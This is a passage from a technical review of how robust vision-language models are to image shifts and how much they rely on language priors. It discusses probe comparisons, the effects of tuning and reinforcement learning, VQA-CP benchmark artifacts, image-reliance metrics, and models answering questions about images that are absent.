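Li and colleagues compare the VLM with CLIP's single vector, and Fu and colleagues compare it with a readout designed for the task. A VLM can easily do better than CLIP's vector and worse than the readout. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for both comparisons. It compares the text answers of several VLMs with linear probes trained on the average of the encoder's features. The table's figures for CLIP presumably come from matching images with the text of the labels.

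| Task | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B, text answer | Probe on LLaVA's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 77.5% | 27.3% | 92.1% |
| Counting up to four objects | 49.0% | 81.0% | 93.0% |

LLaVA scores between CLIP and the probe on counting but far below both on breeds and species. *Blinded by Language* similarly reports that VLMs were 10% to 15% less accurate than their own encoders at recognising objects but better at counting and at questions about relations. It attributes part of the deficit to answers in the wrong format, which count as errors when generated text is scored.

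Wrong formats can hardly explain the result for breeds and species, because a probe on the language model's output scored only 30.0%, about as low as the text answers. A probe on the connector's output still scored 88.0%. Chandhok and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because only 0.17% of LLaVA's instruction examples concern dog breeds. LLaVA-NeXT's text answers on dog breeds improved from 31.0% with a 7-billion-parameter language model to 49.4% with a 34-billion-parameter one, while the probe on the encoder stayed at 90% to 91%.

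The text answers were better than the probes only on spatial relations. Chandhok and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoders are weak at spatial tasks. A more likely explanation is that averaging the features of all patches removes much of the information about where each object is. LLaVA's 93.2% on the left/right pairs shows that CLIP's encoder preserves this information, at least for simple scenes.

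### Details without names

The language model may be less able to use visual details that it has no words for. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLMs Need Words* by splitting a semantic correspondence task into two sets of more than 11,000 questions each. One set covers parts with familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and the other covers parts without them, such as the junction of two tubes in its frame. The researchers also built two matching tasks. One uses familiar shapes, such as stars and circles, as well as random squiggles, and the other uses the faces of celebrities and of people who don't exist.

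The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning. The readout again compares features without training, here at the best layer of the language model.

| What the model had to match | Direct answer | With written reasoning | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Unnamed parts | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
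| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Celebrities | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

With written reasoning, the model was almost as accurate as the readout on named parts. It often wrote down the part's name and then looked for the same name among the candidates. On squiggles, reasoning made the answers much worse. According to Shahgir and colleagues, the model wrote inaccurate descriptions of the shapes and relied on them. The logit lens gave further evidence that the model relies on names. From layer to layer, the vectors of a familiar shape decoded into increasingly precise words, ending with its name, while those of unfamiliar shapes did not.

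The explanation fits some results less well than others. The gap between the model's accuracy and the readout's was almost the same for celebrities (7.6 points) and unknown faces (8.4 points), and for the smallest InternVL3.5 model it was larger for named parts than for unnamed ones. Named and unnamed items also differ in appearance. Squiggles resemble each other more than a star resembles a circle, so the readouts were less accurate on squiggles.

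A better test is to change the names and leave the images alone. Shahgir and colleagues taught models arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes, and the models then matched those shapes more accurately. The names contained no information about the shapes, so this is good evidence that having a label helps.

This could matter for robustness, because a sketch of an ostrich may still lead the language model to the word "ostrich", while a change in an unnamed detail of its feet does not affect the answer. A test that only involves naming objects would then overstate how much of the image the model can use under shift. None of these experiments tests that prediction directly.

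### Presence and use

A general objection to arguments from probes is that researchers train the probe on the task, often with thousands of labelled examples, while a VLM has to answer without this training. The probe's score shows that the features contain the information, but not that a system without such training should be able to find it. For example, the probe for dog breeds learned from labelled dogs, whereas LLaVA's instruction data contained very few. Chandhok and colleagues also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, which checks whether a probe could have learned the task from the labels alone but does not make the comparison with the VLM fairer.

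The objection is weaker against the readouts of Fu, Shahgir and their colleagues, because only the depth readout has trained parameters. But the person who designed the readout knew the task and specified which points to compare, while the VLM has to work this out from the question.

The tuning experiments are better evidence against this objection because they give the VLM the training it lacked. When Fu and colleagues trained the language model on each task, accuracy improved on the same frozen features, so a language model could use these features, not just a specialised probe. Tuning the prompt also gave the model examples of the task but improved accuracy little, so the difficulty was not just in understanding what to do. Shahgir and colleagues found that models trained directly on matching did better than models that had learned arbitrary names for the shapes, even though the logit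 lens showed less distinct words for the shapes in the directly trained models. Those models had apparently learned to compare the shapes without translating them into words.

These results show that the visual features did not prevent the language model from succeeding, and that training on the language side can teach it to use some of the information that it did not use after its original training. They do not establish that the language model should have succeeded before the extra training.

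Language models can make better use of evidence already in the image, even without further training. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used attention in the model's deeper layers to locate the relevant parts of the image and masked the rest. This raised accuracy for models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

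## How instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change robustness

Training a VLM after its parts have been joined can raise its score on shifted images for several reasons. The model may learn the answer format that the benchmark's scoring expects. If the encoder isn't frozen, its features may improve. The language model may learn to use the features better, or it may acquire a stronger language prior and guess right more often. Of these changes, only better features and better use of them improve the model's visual perception.

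Answer format alone can greatly change a model's score. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, tuned VLMs on VQAv2, a dataset of photographs with questions and short answers. A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model scored 3.3% on it before tuning and 72.5% afterwards. The scoring compares each output with short answers from ten people, so the 3.3% probably reflects long answers rather than poor vision. Mireku, Attah-Anyen and colleagues, in *Do Safety-Aligned Vision-Language Models Degrade Differently Under Common Image Corruptions?*, had the same problem when their scoring rejected a full sentence about two bike handles because the expected answer was "2". Comparing a tuned model with an untuned one is therefore a poor test of vision unless both already answer in the right format.

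### Tuning on questions and answers

Comparing different ways of tuning the same model mostly avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues did so with PaliGemma-3B, a small VLM from Google, which they tuned on 444,000 VQAv2 questions and then tested on nine other datasets. Besides plain tuning, they tried methods that keep the model close to its original weights. WiSE-FT averages the weights from before and after tuning. FTP limits how far each layer can move. If $\theta_0$ are a layer's original weights, $\theta$ its current weights and $\gamma$ a limit learned during training, FTP replaces $\theta$ with

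$$\tilde\theta=\theta_0+\frac{\theta-\theta_0}{\max(1,\ \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert/\gamma)}.$$

A layer moves back to distance $\gamma$ only if it is beyond the limit. SPD pulls a layer back only when the latest training step points against the direction the layer has moved so far.

| Test set | What changes | Before tuning | Plain tuning | WiSE-FT | FTP | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Nothing (reference) | 54.4% | 86.3% | 71.4% | 81.8% | 87.4% |
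| IV-VQA | Image: an irrelevant object is missing | 64.0% | 94.4% | 85.1% | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| CV-VQA | Image: a relevant object is missing, so the answer changes | 44.7% | 69.4% | 64.6% | 67.9% | 68.9% |
| VQA-Rephrasings | Wording of the question | 50.1% | 78.9% | 66.4% | 76.7% | 79.5% |
| VQA-CE | Image and question: familiar combinations mislead | 30.7% | 71.7% | 48.7% | 64.1% | 73.5% |
| Three distant datasets, average | Source of both images and questions | 20.1% | 37.8% | 33.9% | 42.0% | 38.9% |

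SPD has the highest scores on most of the test sets, but its lead over plain tuning is small. It is also 1.1 points more accurate than plain tuning on VQAv2, so it may just be a slightly better model overall. FTP, by contrast, is 4.5 points less accurate than plain tuning on VQAv2 but 4.2 points more accurate on the distant datasets, which involve text in photographs, poor-quality pictures and questions that need outside knowledge. WiSE-FT works well for image classifiers but does badly here, probably because it averages the tuned model with a much weaker untuned one.

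Huang and colleagues also tuned all of PaliGemma's weights on a tenth of the data. Plain tuning and SPD both reached 95.8% on VQAv2, but SPD scored higher on the six datasets closer to VQAv2 (63.9% versus 60.7%) and on the distant ones (32.5% versus 26.6%). Because both methods have the same VQAv2 accuracy, these gaps are differences in effective robustness. However, the model reached only 86.3% in the main experiment, so 95.8% is suspiciously high and may mean that the training and validation samples overlap.

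The benchmark also includes VQA-CP, where plain tuning scored 86.2%, almost the same as on VQAv2. However, Huang and colleagues trained on VQAv2 rather than on VQA-CP's own training set. Because VQA-CP is a rearrangement of VQAv2, the training data probably included many of the test questions, so the score is not evidence of robustness to changed answer frequencies.

Some evidence suggests that tuning increases the influence of the question. Huang and colleagues measured how far the model's features for each test image, each question and the two together were from those of the training data. Plain tuning raised the correlation between the question's distance and the joint distance from 0.34 to 0.48, while the correlation for the image fell from 0.32 to 0.29. This may reflect a stronger language prior, but the correlations describe features, not answers. They also report that more robust methods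 have weaker correlations, but FTP's are higher than plain tuning's for both the question (0.58) and the image (0.34).

### Does reinforcement learning improve the encoder?

Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, tested how the last stage of training changes the encoder. "MLLM" is another name for a VLM, and "SFT" is supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training used in instruction tuning. They first trained all parts of several VLMs on 3.2 million examples, then continued with 20,000 questions that each had a good and a bad answer. One version of each model learned to reproduce the good answers. The other used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

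$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid v,q)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid v,q)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability a reference model assigns to it, $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the good and bad answers, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the model favours the good answer over the bad one more strongly than the reference model does. Song and colleagues count DPO as reinforcement learning, although the model generates no answers during this training.

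With one encoder, the DPO version was 4.2 points more accurate than the supervised version on text and charts and 2.4 points more accurate on other visually demanding questions. On questions that depend mostly on knowledge, the advantage was typically about 0.3 points. Song and colleagues then removed the encoders from the VLMs and trained small classifiers on their features. The DPO encoders scored up to about 2 points higher on ImageNet and about 1 point higher at assigning image patches to objects in one of the comparisons. With DPO, the training signal that reached the encoder was also more concentrated on the parts of the image relevant to the question.

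DPO had the advantage of training on the bad answers, which supervised training did not use. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would be stronger if both methods used the same information. They also compared supervised training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates and improves its own answers. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO scored 53.9% on ImageNet, compared with 52.0% for supervised training, and averaged 65.9% on the VLM benchmarks, compared with 62.8%.

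To test whether the features had become more useful, they froze the trained encoders and built new VLMs with them. The new VLM averaged 52.4% with the original SigLIP2 encoder, 54.6% with an encoder from supervised training, and 55.6% with one from DPO. Supervised training alone therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement. Liu, Kamath and colleagues had found that LLaVA-OneVision's features did worse than those of its original encoder on segmentation and matching. Both results can be true, because tuning may make features easier for a language model to use but worse for other purposes.

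All of these tests use ordinary images. An encoder that gains 2 points on ImageNet would probably also gain accuracy on shifted images, even if its effective robustness stayed the same.

### What the reward requires

A better score after reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean the model learned anything from the training images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on geometry problems, keeping the encoder frozen and varying what accompanied each question. Before training, the model answered 17.5% of the test problems correctly with the real images and 6.8% without an image. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

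| Shown with the question in training | Gain, tested with real images | Gain, tested without images |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 | 3.6 |
| Text derived from the image | 17.1 | 3.7 |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 4.4 |
| Grey image | 12.5 | 3.2 |

Training with grey images produced about half the gain of training with real ones, and nearly four fifths in the 7-billion-parameter model. The gains mostly disappeared when the test images were missing, so the models had apparently learned, without real images in training, something that helped them answer questions about images. They seem to have learned more than the answer format, because the proportions were similar on questions that the original model already answered in a usable form.

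To find the source of the gain, Ye and colleagues tested models on pairs of images that differ in one detail, which changes the correct answer. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so a model that ignores the image scores zero. Scores for reading a value at a marked position rose by 14.3 points after training with real images and by 13.8 points after training with grey ones. Scores for finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate rose by only 1.8 points with real images and fell by 2.8 points with grey ones.

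Longer training made the models worse at finding points. In two 400-step runs with real images and a trainable encoder, accuracy on the geometry problems rose to 43.6% and 45.3%, but accuracy on the pairs with named points fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. Changes to the encoder may have contributed, but at least some of this damage must occur outside it, because the models trained on grey images had frozen encoders and still each failed on 45 to 51 pairs that the original model had solved. They mostly failed on the same pairs and gave the same wrong answers.

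The results were very different when the training questions required the model to find something in the image. Ye and colleagues trained only the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using plots with 8 or 12 labelled points and questions such as "What is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?" On new plots with 20 points, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. Training on grey images for 30 steps produced almost none of this gain. When the real images came with a caption that answered the question, the gain was nearly two thirds smaller.

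This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can improve how a language model uses unchanged visual features, but the training has to make those features necessary for earning the reward. It is unclear whether the skill also holds up under blur or a change of drawing style, because the test plots differed from the training plots mainly in the number of points.

### Hard negatives and the grey-image control

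A hard negative is a wrong answer that differs from the right one in a single detail, such as "left of" instead of "right of". In theory, training on such answers forces a model to use details in the image. Chodavarapu (2026) tested this in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* with 2,860 questions about positions, colours, counts and parts, each with two hard negatives. He tuned three VLMs on about 2,000 of the questions and tested them on 423 others, once with the real image and once with a uniform grey one.

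| Model | Real image, before | Grey image, before | Real image, after | Grey image, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.5% | 39.2% | 51.1% | 44.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.0% | 39.0% | 59.8% | 42.6% |
| Idefics2-8B | 52.2% | 45.9% | 52.6% | 48.8% |

After training, LLaVA-1.5 improved by 2.6 points with the real image but by 5.4 points with the grey one, so its image gain (the difference between the two scores) fell from 9.3 to 6.5 points. On questions about position, the gain fell from 8.8 points to slightly below zero, so the model's higher score on those questions came from the text. After the same training, LLaVA-NeXT's image gain rose from 14.0 to 17.2 points. The training therefore seems to have taught LLaVA-1.5 to rely more on the wording and LLaVA-NeXT to use the image better.

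The hard negatives contributed little. Training LLaVA-1.5 only on the correct answers gave 51.3%, about the same as the full method. Chodavarapu found that in his first implementation, 97% of the positions that counted towards the loss were image placeholders rather than answer words. That version lowered LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on an independent counting test from 63.1% to 12.6%.

A model may have learned something visual even if its image gain falls. On questions about position from CV-Bench, an independent benchmark, all three models improved with the real image: LLaVA-1.5 from 57.6% to 60.8%, LLaVA-NeXT from 62.8% to 85.9% and Idefics2 from 63.8% to 69.8%. Without the image, the two LLaVA models stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. Chodavarapu asked each question with the answer options in both orders. With only the benchmark's own order, LLaVA-1.5's gain looked twice as large and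 Idefics2's almost disappeared.

The training also made LLaVA-1.5 more likely to answer that an object is present. On the hardest part of POPE, where half of the correct answers are "yes", the share of "yes" answers rose from 43% to 62% and accuracy fell by 4.8 points.

### Matched models on damaged images

Comparing a model with its own further-trained version on damaged images is the most direct way to see how the last stages of training affect robustness. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with five versions that other developers had trained to write out their reasoning, most of them with reinforcement learning. On six general benchmarks, corruptions such as noise and blur lowered the original model's score by an average of 12.3 points and the reasoning versions' scores by 12.0 to 14.0.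 For Qwen3-VL-8B, the loss was 11.0 points in the ordinary version and 13.8 in the reasoning version. Robustness to corruption thus seems to come mostly from the original model, and training for reasoning does not improve it.

The differences were larger when the image stayed clear but contained something irrelevant. Sun and colleagues used an image generator to add misleading content, such as extra labels, to 506 images, and people checked that the correct answers had not changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 points on these images, while its reasoning versions lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Many of their wrong answers mentioned the added content. Presumably, the visual features were good enough to recognise this content, and the models erred by treating it as evidence.

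Mireku and colleagues made a similar comparison for alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and people's preferences. They tested four pairs of base and aligned models on noise, blur, changes in brightness and compression from ImageNet-C, a standard set of image corruptions. They divided the aligned model's errors on corrupted images by the base model's, so a value below 1 means the aligned model made fewer errors. The average was 0.64 for Qwen2-VL-2B, 0.90 for Gemma-3-4B, 1.10 for InternVL2.5-2B and 1.19 for the model they list as Gemma-3-7B.

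This ratio mixes robustness with accuracy on clean images. On GQA, a benchmark about objects and their relations, instruction tuning cut Qwen2-VL's error rate on clean images from 70% to 20%, a ratio of 0.29. On damaged images the ratio was 0.54. The tuned model still made fewer errors on damaged images, but its relative advantage was smaller than on clean ones, which is hardly a gain in robustness.

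The samples are also too small for firm conclusions. According to the paper's description, three of the pairs had only ten questions per dataset, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 16 points. The InternVL2.5 pair, the only one that isolates preference training, had 50 questions per dataset, but its base model's reported accuracy on GQA rose from 20% at weak blur to 50% at strong blur, which is almost certainly noise. Mireku and colleagues call the study preliminary and warn against generalising from any single pair.

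### A bound on the loss under shift

*Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh et al., 2025) analyzes theoretically how much worse a VLM can perform on data that differ from its instruction-tuning data. Its measure is based on the mutual information between the input (image and question together) and the answer.

Mutual information alone would be misleading, because some subjects allow less varied answers than others. Suppose a model's answers carry 2.0 units of information about the input on everyday photographs and 1.0 on medical images. If the correct answers carry 2.2 and 1.1, the model is actually closer to the correct level on the medical images. Effective mutual information therefore subtracts the information in the correct answers:

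$$\mathrm{EMI}(P)=I_P(v,q;\hat a)-I_P(v,q;a),$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the data, $\hat a$ the model's answer and $a$ the correct one. In the example it is −0.2 for the photographs and −0.1 for the medical images. The idea resembles effective robustness, which also subtracts a baseline.

Let $P$ now be the tuning data and $Q$ the test data. The simpler of two theorems states that

$$\mathrm{EMI}(P)-\mathrm{EMI}(Q)\le \hat H\left(\sqrt{D(P_v,Q_v)}+\sqrt{D(P_q,Q_q)}\right)+8(\delta_P+\delta_Q)^{1/4}.$$

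$D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. It compares the images in the two datasets and, separately, the questions. $\hat H$ is the largest combined uncertainty of the correct answer and the model's answer over all inputs. The constants $\delta_P$ and $\delta_Q$ are upper limits on how much the overall mix of the model's answers differs from the mix of correct answers. The bound grows as the images or the questions differ more from the tuning data, and it can be large even if the actual loss is small.

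The theorem assumes that three relationships are the same in both datasets: which images go with a given question, which questions go with a given image, and which answers are correct for a given image and question. These assumptions are stronger than they look. The distribution of images is

$$p(v)=\sum_q p(v\mid q)\,p(q).$$

If neither the questions nor the images that go with each question change, the images as a whole can't change. The simple theorem therefore doesn't cover a purely visual shift such as blur, although Oh and colleagues present visual shift as a special case of it. The second theorem drops the three assumptions and adds a term for each relationship that changes, so it applies to blur, but its bound is looser.

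Oh and colleagues tested the simpler bound on four LLaVA models under 61 shifts, including blur, frost, typing errors and translated questions. The estimated loss correlated with the estimated bound at 0.75 for artificial shifts and 0.57 for natural ones. This suggests that distance from the tuning data helps predict the loss, but a correlation can't confirm that the bound holds.

The measure is also higher when answers depend more on the input, whether or not they are right. A model that reversed every "yes" and "no" would have the same mutual information as one that was always correct. And because the input includes the question, a model that ignores the image can still score above zero. The conditional mutual information $I(v;\hat a\mid q)$ would separate the image's effect from the question's, because it is zero for a model that ignores the image.

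Oh and colleagues use distance from the tuning data to explain a 2023 result by Zhai and colleagues, that VLMs do poorly at simple image classification. Later work suggests that at least part of the loss occurs outside the encoder, although people have often taken such results as evidence that tuning erodes what the encoder had learned. Chandhok and colleagues could still read dog breeds and bird species from the output of LLaVA-1.5's connector, even though the model's own answers were mostly wrong. Plain tuning on VQAv2 improved PaliGemma on every shifted dataset that Huang and colleagues tried, and the *VLM Robustness* notes report that about a thousand tuning steps were enough to bring a VLM to the common trend line. But tuning can do harm when it changes too little of the model. When Huang and colleagues tuned only PaliGemma's final layer on another dataset, GQA, its average accuracy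 on the six datasets closer to VQAv2 fell from 45.7% to 39.6%, while plain tuning raised it to 57.1%.

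## What a language prior is and how reliance on it is measured

A model can draw on three kinds of prior to answer a visual question correctly without using the image, and a test may remove one kind but leave the others.

Some priors are correlations between the questions and answers in a particular dataset. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions in the original VQA dataset that begin "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy. The people who wrote the questions were looking at the images, so they mostly asked about things that were there.

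World knowledge, such as the fact that bananas are usually yellow or that ostriches have two legs, holds beyond any one dataset. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. In a picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose right answer is 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the models tested answered 114.

Answer options can also reveal the answer. This may happen in the *VLM Robustness* questions, whose wrong options resemble the correct one. If the options are "a red cup left of a plate", "a blue cup left of a plate", "a red bowl left of a plate" and "a red cup right of a plate", a model can guess that the first is correct because each of the others changes one detail of it.

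Using a prior is not always a mistake. For two possible answers $a_1$ and $a_2$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(a_1\mid v,q)}{p(a_2\mid v,q)}=\frac{p(a_1\mid q)}{p(a_2\mid q)}\cdot\frac{p(v\mid a_1,q)}{p(v\mid a_2,q)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the prior and the second is the evidence from the image. If 95 of 100 ostrich photographs show two legs and the other five show one, the prior odds are 19 to 1 for "two". A blurred photograph that favours "one" by 4 to 1 reduces the odds for "two" to 19 to 4, so "two" is still the better answer. A sharp photograph that favours "one" by 1,000 to 1 changes the odds to about 53 to 1 for "one", so a model would be wrong to answer "two".

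Relying on a prior is therefore reasonable when the image leaves real doubt and the prior odds are right for the images at hand. Regularities in one dataset often give the wrong odds for images from another source. Cues in the answer options are of little use outside a test, because people who ask about a picture rarely supply possible answers.

### Balanced pairs and changed answer frequencies

Goyal and colleagues tried to weaken the regularities in VQA by finding a second image for every question. Crowd workers saw 24 images similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about twice as many image-question pairs as VQA. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable image, for example when they needed a banana that wasn't yellow. The method therefore works better against dataset regularities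 than against strong world knowledge.

The table shows accuracy for a model that receives only the question, a similar model that also receives the image, and MCB, which won the 2016 VQA competition.

| Model | Trained and tested on VQA | Trained on VQA, tested on VQA v2 | Trained and tested on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Question and image | 54.4% | 47.6% | 51.6% |
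| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

On the balanced test, the models with and without the image each lost 6.8 points. The difference between them stayed at 6.2 points, so the balanced test mainly removed accuracy that had come from the text. Training on VQA v2 increased the difference to 8.6 points, or 7.8 with a training set of the original size, which suggests that balanced data taught the model to use the image somewhat more.

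VQA v2 still has similar answer frequencies in training and test, so a model can still answer some questions correctly by learning which answers are common. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) therefore rearranged both versions of VQA into VQA-CP ("changing priors") in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They grouped questions by their first words and their answer, and put each group entirely into either the training set or the test set. For example, questions that start with "What color is the" might be in the training set if the answer is "white" and in the test set if it is "black". They did not change the distribution of the images.

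On the version made from VQA v2, MCB's accuracy fell from 59.7% to 36.3%, and a question-only model's fell from 43.0% to 16.0%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on priors. The drop probably overstates their reliance a little, because even an ideal model that combined the training frequencies with the evidence in the image would now have the wrong prior odds and lose some accuracy on unclear images.

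### Gains on VQA-CP without better vision

Over the next two years, researchers published many methods that raised accuracy on VQA-CP. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found that many of these methods exploited how the dataset was built. Answers that are common in training are rare in the test set and vice versa, so a method can raise its accuracy by avoiding answers that were common in training.

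A program that uses neither the image nor most of the question demonstrates this. It identifies the type of question from the first few words and picks an answer at random, with the training frequencies inverted so that rarer answers are picked more often. On the VQA-CP test set it scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on number questions, better than any published method in the comparison. It scored almost zero on all other questions.

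Two common practices hid the problem. Most researchers chose their settings on the test set, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. They also retrained their models on VQA v2 before checking accuracy on ordinary data, and the answers there are too evenly distributed for the trick to lower accuracy much. Teney and colleagues held out 8,000 questions from VQA-CP's training set and tested the same trained model on those and on the test set. Blocking a standard model's top answer to every question raised its yes/no accuracy from 43.0% to 82.4% on the test set but lowered it from 79.5% to 44.1% on the held-out questions.

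A seemingly more serious group of methods trained models to respond to the parts of an image that people had marked as relevant. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated this training with the wrong parts marked.

| Regions marked as relevant | HINT, VQA-CP test | SCR, VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
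| Those people had marked | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| The irrelevant ones | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random ones, new in every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Two such methods, HINT and SCR, improved accuracy just as much with random image regions as with relevant ones. A method that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data reached 48.9% accuracy. Accuracy on the training set fell in every case, so Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by making the model rely less on how often each answer appeared in training.

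With the human markings, the image region that most influenced a correct answer was more often a relevant one, but this was still true of only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend the general approach, arguing that the image features in these experiments often lacked the relevant content and that such methods do much better when it is present. The 2020 results therefore show that a gain on VQA-CP is poor evidence of better vision, but they don't show that training a model to use the relevant image regions is useless.

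### Measuring reliance with and without the image

Current measures mostly compare a model with itself. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly with the images and 40 without them. Its image-free accuracy is 40% and its image gain is 30 points. The ratio of the two accuracies is 0.57, but this gives the model credit for guessing, since random answers would be right 25% of the time. Ye and colleagues subtract the chance level $c$ from both:

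$$\rho_{\text{blind}}=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}.$$

In the example, this chance-corrected retention is 15/45, or 0.33. For multiple-choice questions, $c$ is the average of one divided by the number of options. For open questions, $c$ is zero.

The correction can make benchmarks with similar raw ratios look very different. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the raw ratio was 0.83 on BLINK and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, so both benchmarks seemed to depend equally little on the image. The corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. Together, the raw and corrected ratios imply that the model's accuracy with images was only about 1.3 times chance on BLINK and 1.8 times chance on MathVerse. Corrected ratios are unreliable when accuracy is this close to chance. If a model scores 30% with images on four-option questions, where chance is 25%, an error of 2 points in its image-free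 accuracy changes $\rho_{\text{blind}}$ by 0.4.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out a weakness in all these figures, which is that a model's output alone does not show whether the model relied on a prior when it had the image. The model in the example may have read the image correctly on all 40 questions that it could also answer without it. Image-free accuracy measures how often a model can answer correctly from the text alone, which it may or may not do when it also has the image.

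Ma and colleagues get somewhat closer by comparing individual answers. Their ViSiP-Bench has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about scenes that are rare but possible, with photographs where they could find them and generated images elsewhere. Each model first answers without the image, which gives its own prior answer $a_B$, and then with it, which gives $a_V$. Questions on which $a_B$ already equals the correct answer $a^*$ are left out of two of the measures:

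- The prior adherence rate is the share of the remaining questions on which $a_V=a_B$.
- Filtered accuracy is the share of the remaining questions on which $a_V=a^*$.

Suppose a model gets two of ten questions right without the image. Given the image for the other eight, it repeats its prior answer on three, answers four correctly and makes a new mistake on one. Its prior adherence rate is 3/8, or 37.5%, and its filtered accuracy is 4/8, or 50%.

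Visual information gain measures how far the image changes the model's confidence in the correct answer. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\mathrm{VIG}=\ln\frac{p_V(a^*)}{1-p_V(a^*)}-\ln\frac{p_B(a^*)}{1-p_B(a^*)},$$

where $p_B$ and $p_V$ are the model's probabilities without and with the image. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.1 to 0.8, VIG is 3.6. If it rises only to 0.4 and the prior answer keeps 0.5, the model still gives the wrong answer, but VIG is 1.8. The image had an effect that accuracy would miss.

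Among 24 models, prior adherence ranged from 26.0% for GPT-5.5 to 72.1% for the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model. GPT-5.5's filtered accuracy was 69.9%, so about 87% of its errors repeated the answer it gave without the image. Ma and colleagues write that adherence does not improve with scale, but their overall results contradict this. In six families of open models, all but one increase in size lowered adherence. In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, it fell from 63.2% at 3 billion parameters to 37.0% at 72 billion. The claim can be true only for some categories of question, if any.

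Prior adherence can also have causes other than a belief about the world. A model that always chose option A would have an adherence rate of 100% if the options stayed in the same order. Fu and colleagues found that VLMs prefer particular letters both with and without an image, so this is a realistic concern for the weaker models.

### Answers about images that are not there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested models on 200 questions about images that were not supplied, in 20 categories from chest X-rays to licence plates. On average, the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning the missing image or expressing any doubt. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, gave the number of a non-existent Texas licence plate. Telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction, raised the rate to 90–100% for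 most of them. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque et al., 2026) found rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten fields.

Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. For each of five kinds of medical image, they asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times, telling it that an image was attached when none was. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, more often in total.

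They then ran four models on six benchmarks with the images removed and the prompts unchanged. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. The paper also gives the number of questions that three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. The other measures can be calculated from these counts. The last column assumes five options per question for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and four for MMMU-Pro, as the paper describes.

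| Benchmark and model | No image | With image | Image gain (points) | Raw ratio | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 17.7 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 18.6 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
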